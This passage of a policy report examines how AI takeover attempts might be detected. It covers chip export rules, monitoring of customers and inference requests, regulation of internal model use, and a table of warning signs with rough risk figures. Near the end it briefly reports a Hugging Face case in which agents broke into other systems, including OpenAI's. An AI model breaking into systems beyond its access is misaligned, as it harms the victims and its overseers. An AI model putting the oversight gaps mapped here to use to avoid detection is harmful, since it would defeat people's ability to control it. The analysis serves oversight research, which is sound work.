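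The closest US rule has a different purpose. It is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for it. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H100s. The public can still comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

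Under this rule, a data centre operator has good reason to find out where its large customers are based, but it does not have to find out what they are running or whether a person is in charge of the work. The threshold is also nearly 50 times the 16 chips that could run a one-terabyte model.

How much privacy people would lose depends on where a government set the threshold for checking customers. Renting 16 H100s would cost about $420,000 a year, so checks on customers of that size would affect businesses but hardly any private individuals. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a very active agent using a model through a provider might spend only $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, and checks at that level would include many small companies.

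Checking what customers ask a model would be much more intrusive than checking who they are. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests, unlike monitoring training runs, affects users' privacy, and that the law here is less developed than the technology. Of the 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference that *Beyond Training* examines, 15 build on technology that large providers already use. But Ansari finds that this readiness depends on cooperation from the company running the model, and that none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable government running the model itself.

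### Looking inside the developer

These checks on customers would not apply to a model used by the company that made it. Many government checks begin when a company is about to release a model. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

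If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, the government would see it only in the last month. By then, the model might have spent five months writing the company's code and helping to train its successor. If the company never released the model, the government might not see it at all. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally (ARI, 2026).

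California's Senate Bill 53, the subject of Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), took effect in January 2026 and already covers some internal use of AI. It requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The state therefore depends on what the company has looked for and found, and the 15-day deadline does not help much if the company takes months to discover an incident.

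The EU AI Act, also in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, that finds the Act covers AI systems companies use only internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari considers the Act undeveloped on how those duties would work while a model is running. It is therefore unclear how much a regulator would learn about what an internal model does day to day.

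The draft SAFE AI Act would give the US government a much closer view of AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, fines for violations, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could still pass stricter laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

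Evaluators who worked at the company every day could ask to see a model's records before an incident, without waiting for the company to decide that something was worth reporting. They would still need time and expertise to understand the records, and they might come to share the company's view of which risks were acceptable.

As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, were before Congress. MONITOR would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. On its own, it would leave the same gap before release as the June order.

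Outside safety auditors may arrive sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them. Their value will depend on whether they can examine internal models and those models' records, or only the company's reports about them.

### Who would see the signs, and would they come in time?

The table compares the main signs. "In time" means before the point of no return, and these judgements are rough.

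| Sign | Route it covers | Who holds the data | Would it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what models wrote and did | Inside the developer | The developer | Yes, if somebody reads them promptly |
| Accounts of chip use | Inside the developer; large rented clusters | Chip owners and users | Possibly, but the technology is not ready |
| Requests to inference providers | Rented access to a model | The providers | Possibly, if they investigate |
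| Customer identities and payments | Rented chips | Cloud companies and banks | Probably, if the AI needs many chips |
| Intrusion alerts and missing capacity | Hijacked computers | The computers' owners | Often, but they may blame human criminals |
| Shared conversations and incident reports | Mainly copies serving customers | The public | Often early, but weak evidence |
| Procurement and budget records | AI working inside an institution | The institution; partly public | Perhaps not, because change is gradual |

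Checking for a common takeover route can be more useful than checking more reliably for a rare one. In the earlier calculation, only a fifth of takeover attempts involved building, so even perfect detection of new construction cut a 10% risk only to 8.2%. Suppose that 80% of attempts would pass through a developer's own computers, and that the developer's records would reveal half of those. Finding nothing in the records would lower the 10% risk to about 6.3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why spending money on reading existing records could make sense even if the readers missed a lot.

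The developer's records are also the most complete, and they exist from the moment a model starts work. In the Hugging Face case, however, the victim noticed first. It could not have known from its own servers that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems. Victims, cloud companies and developers might have saved several days if they had had a quick way to compare what they had seen.
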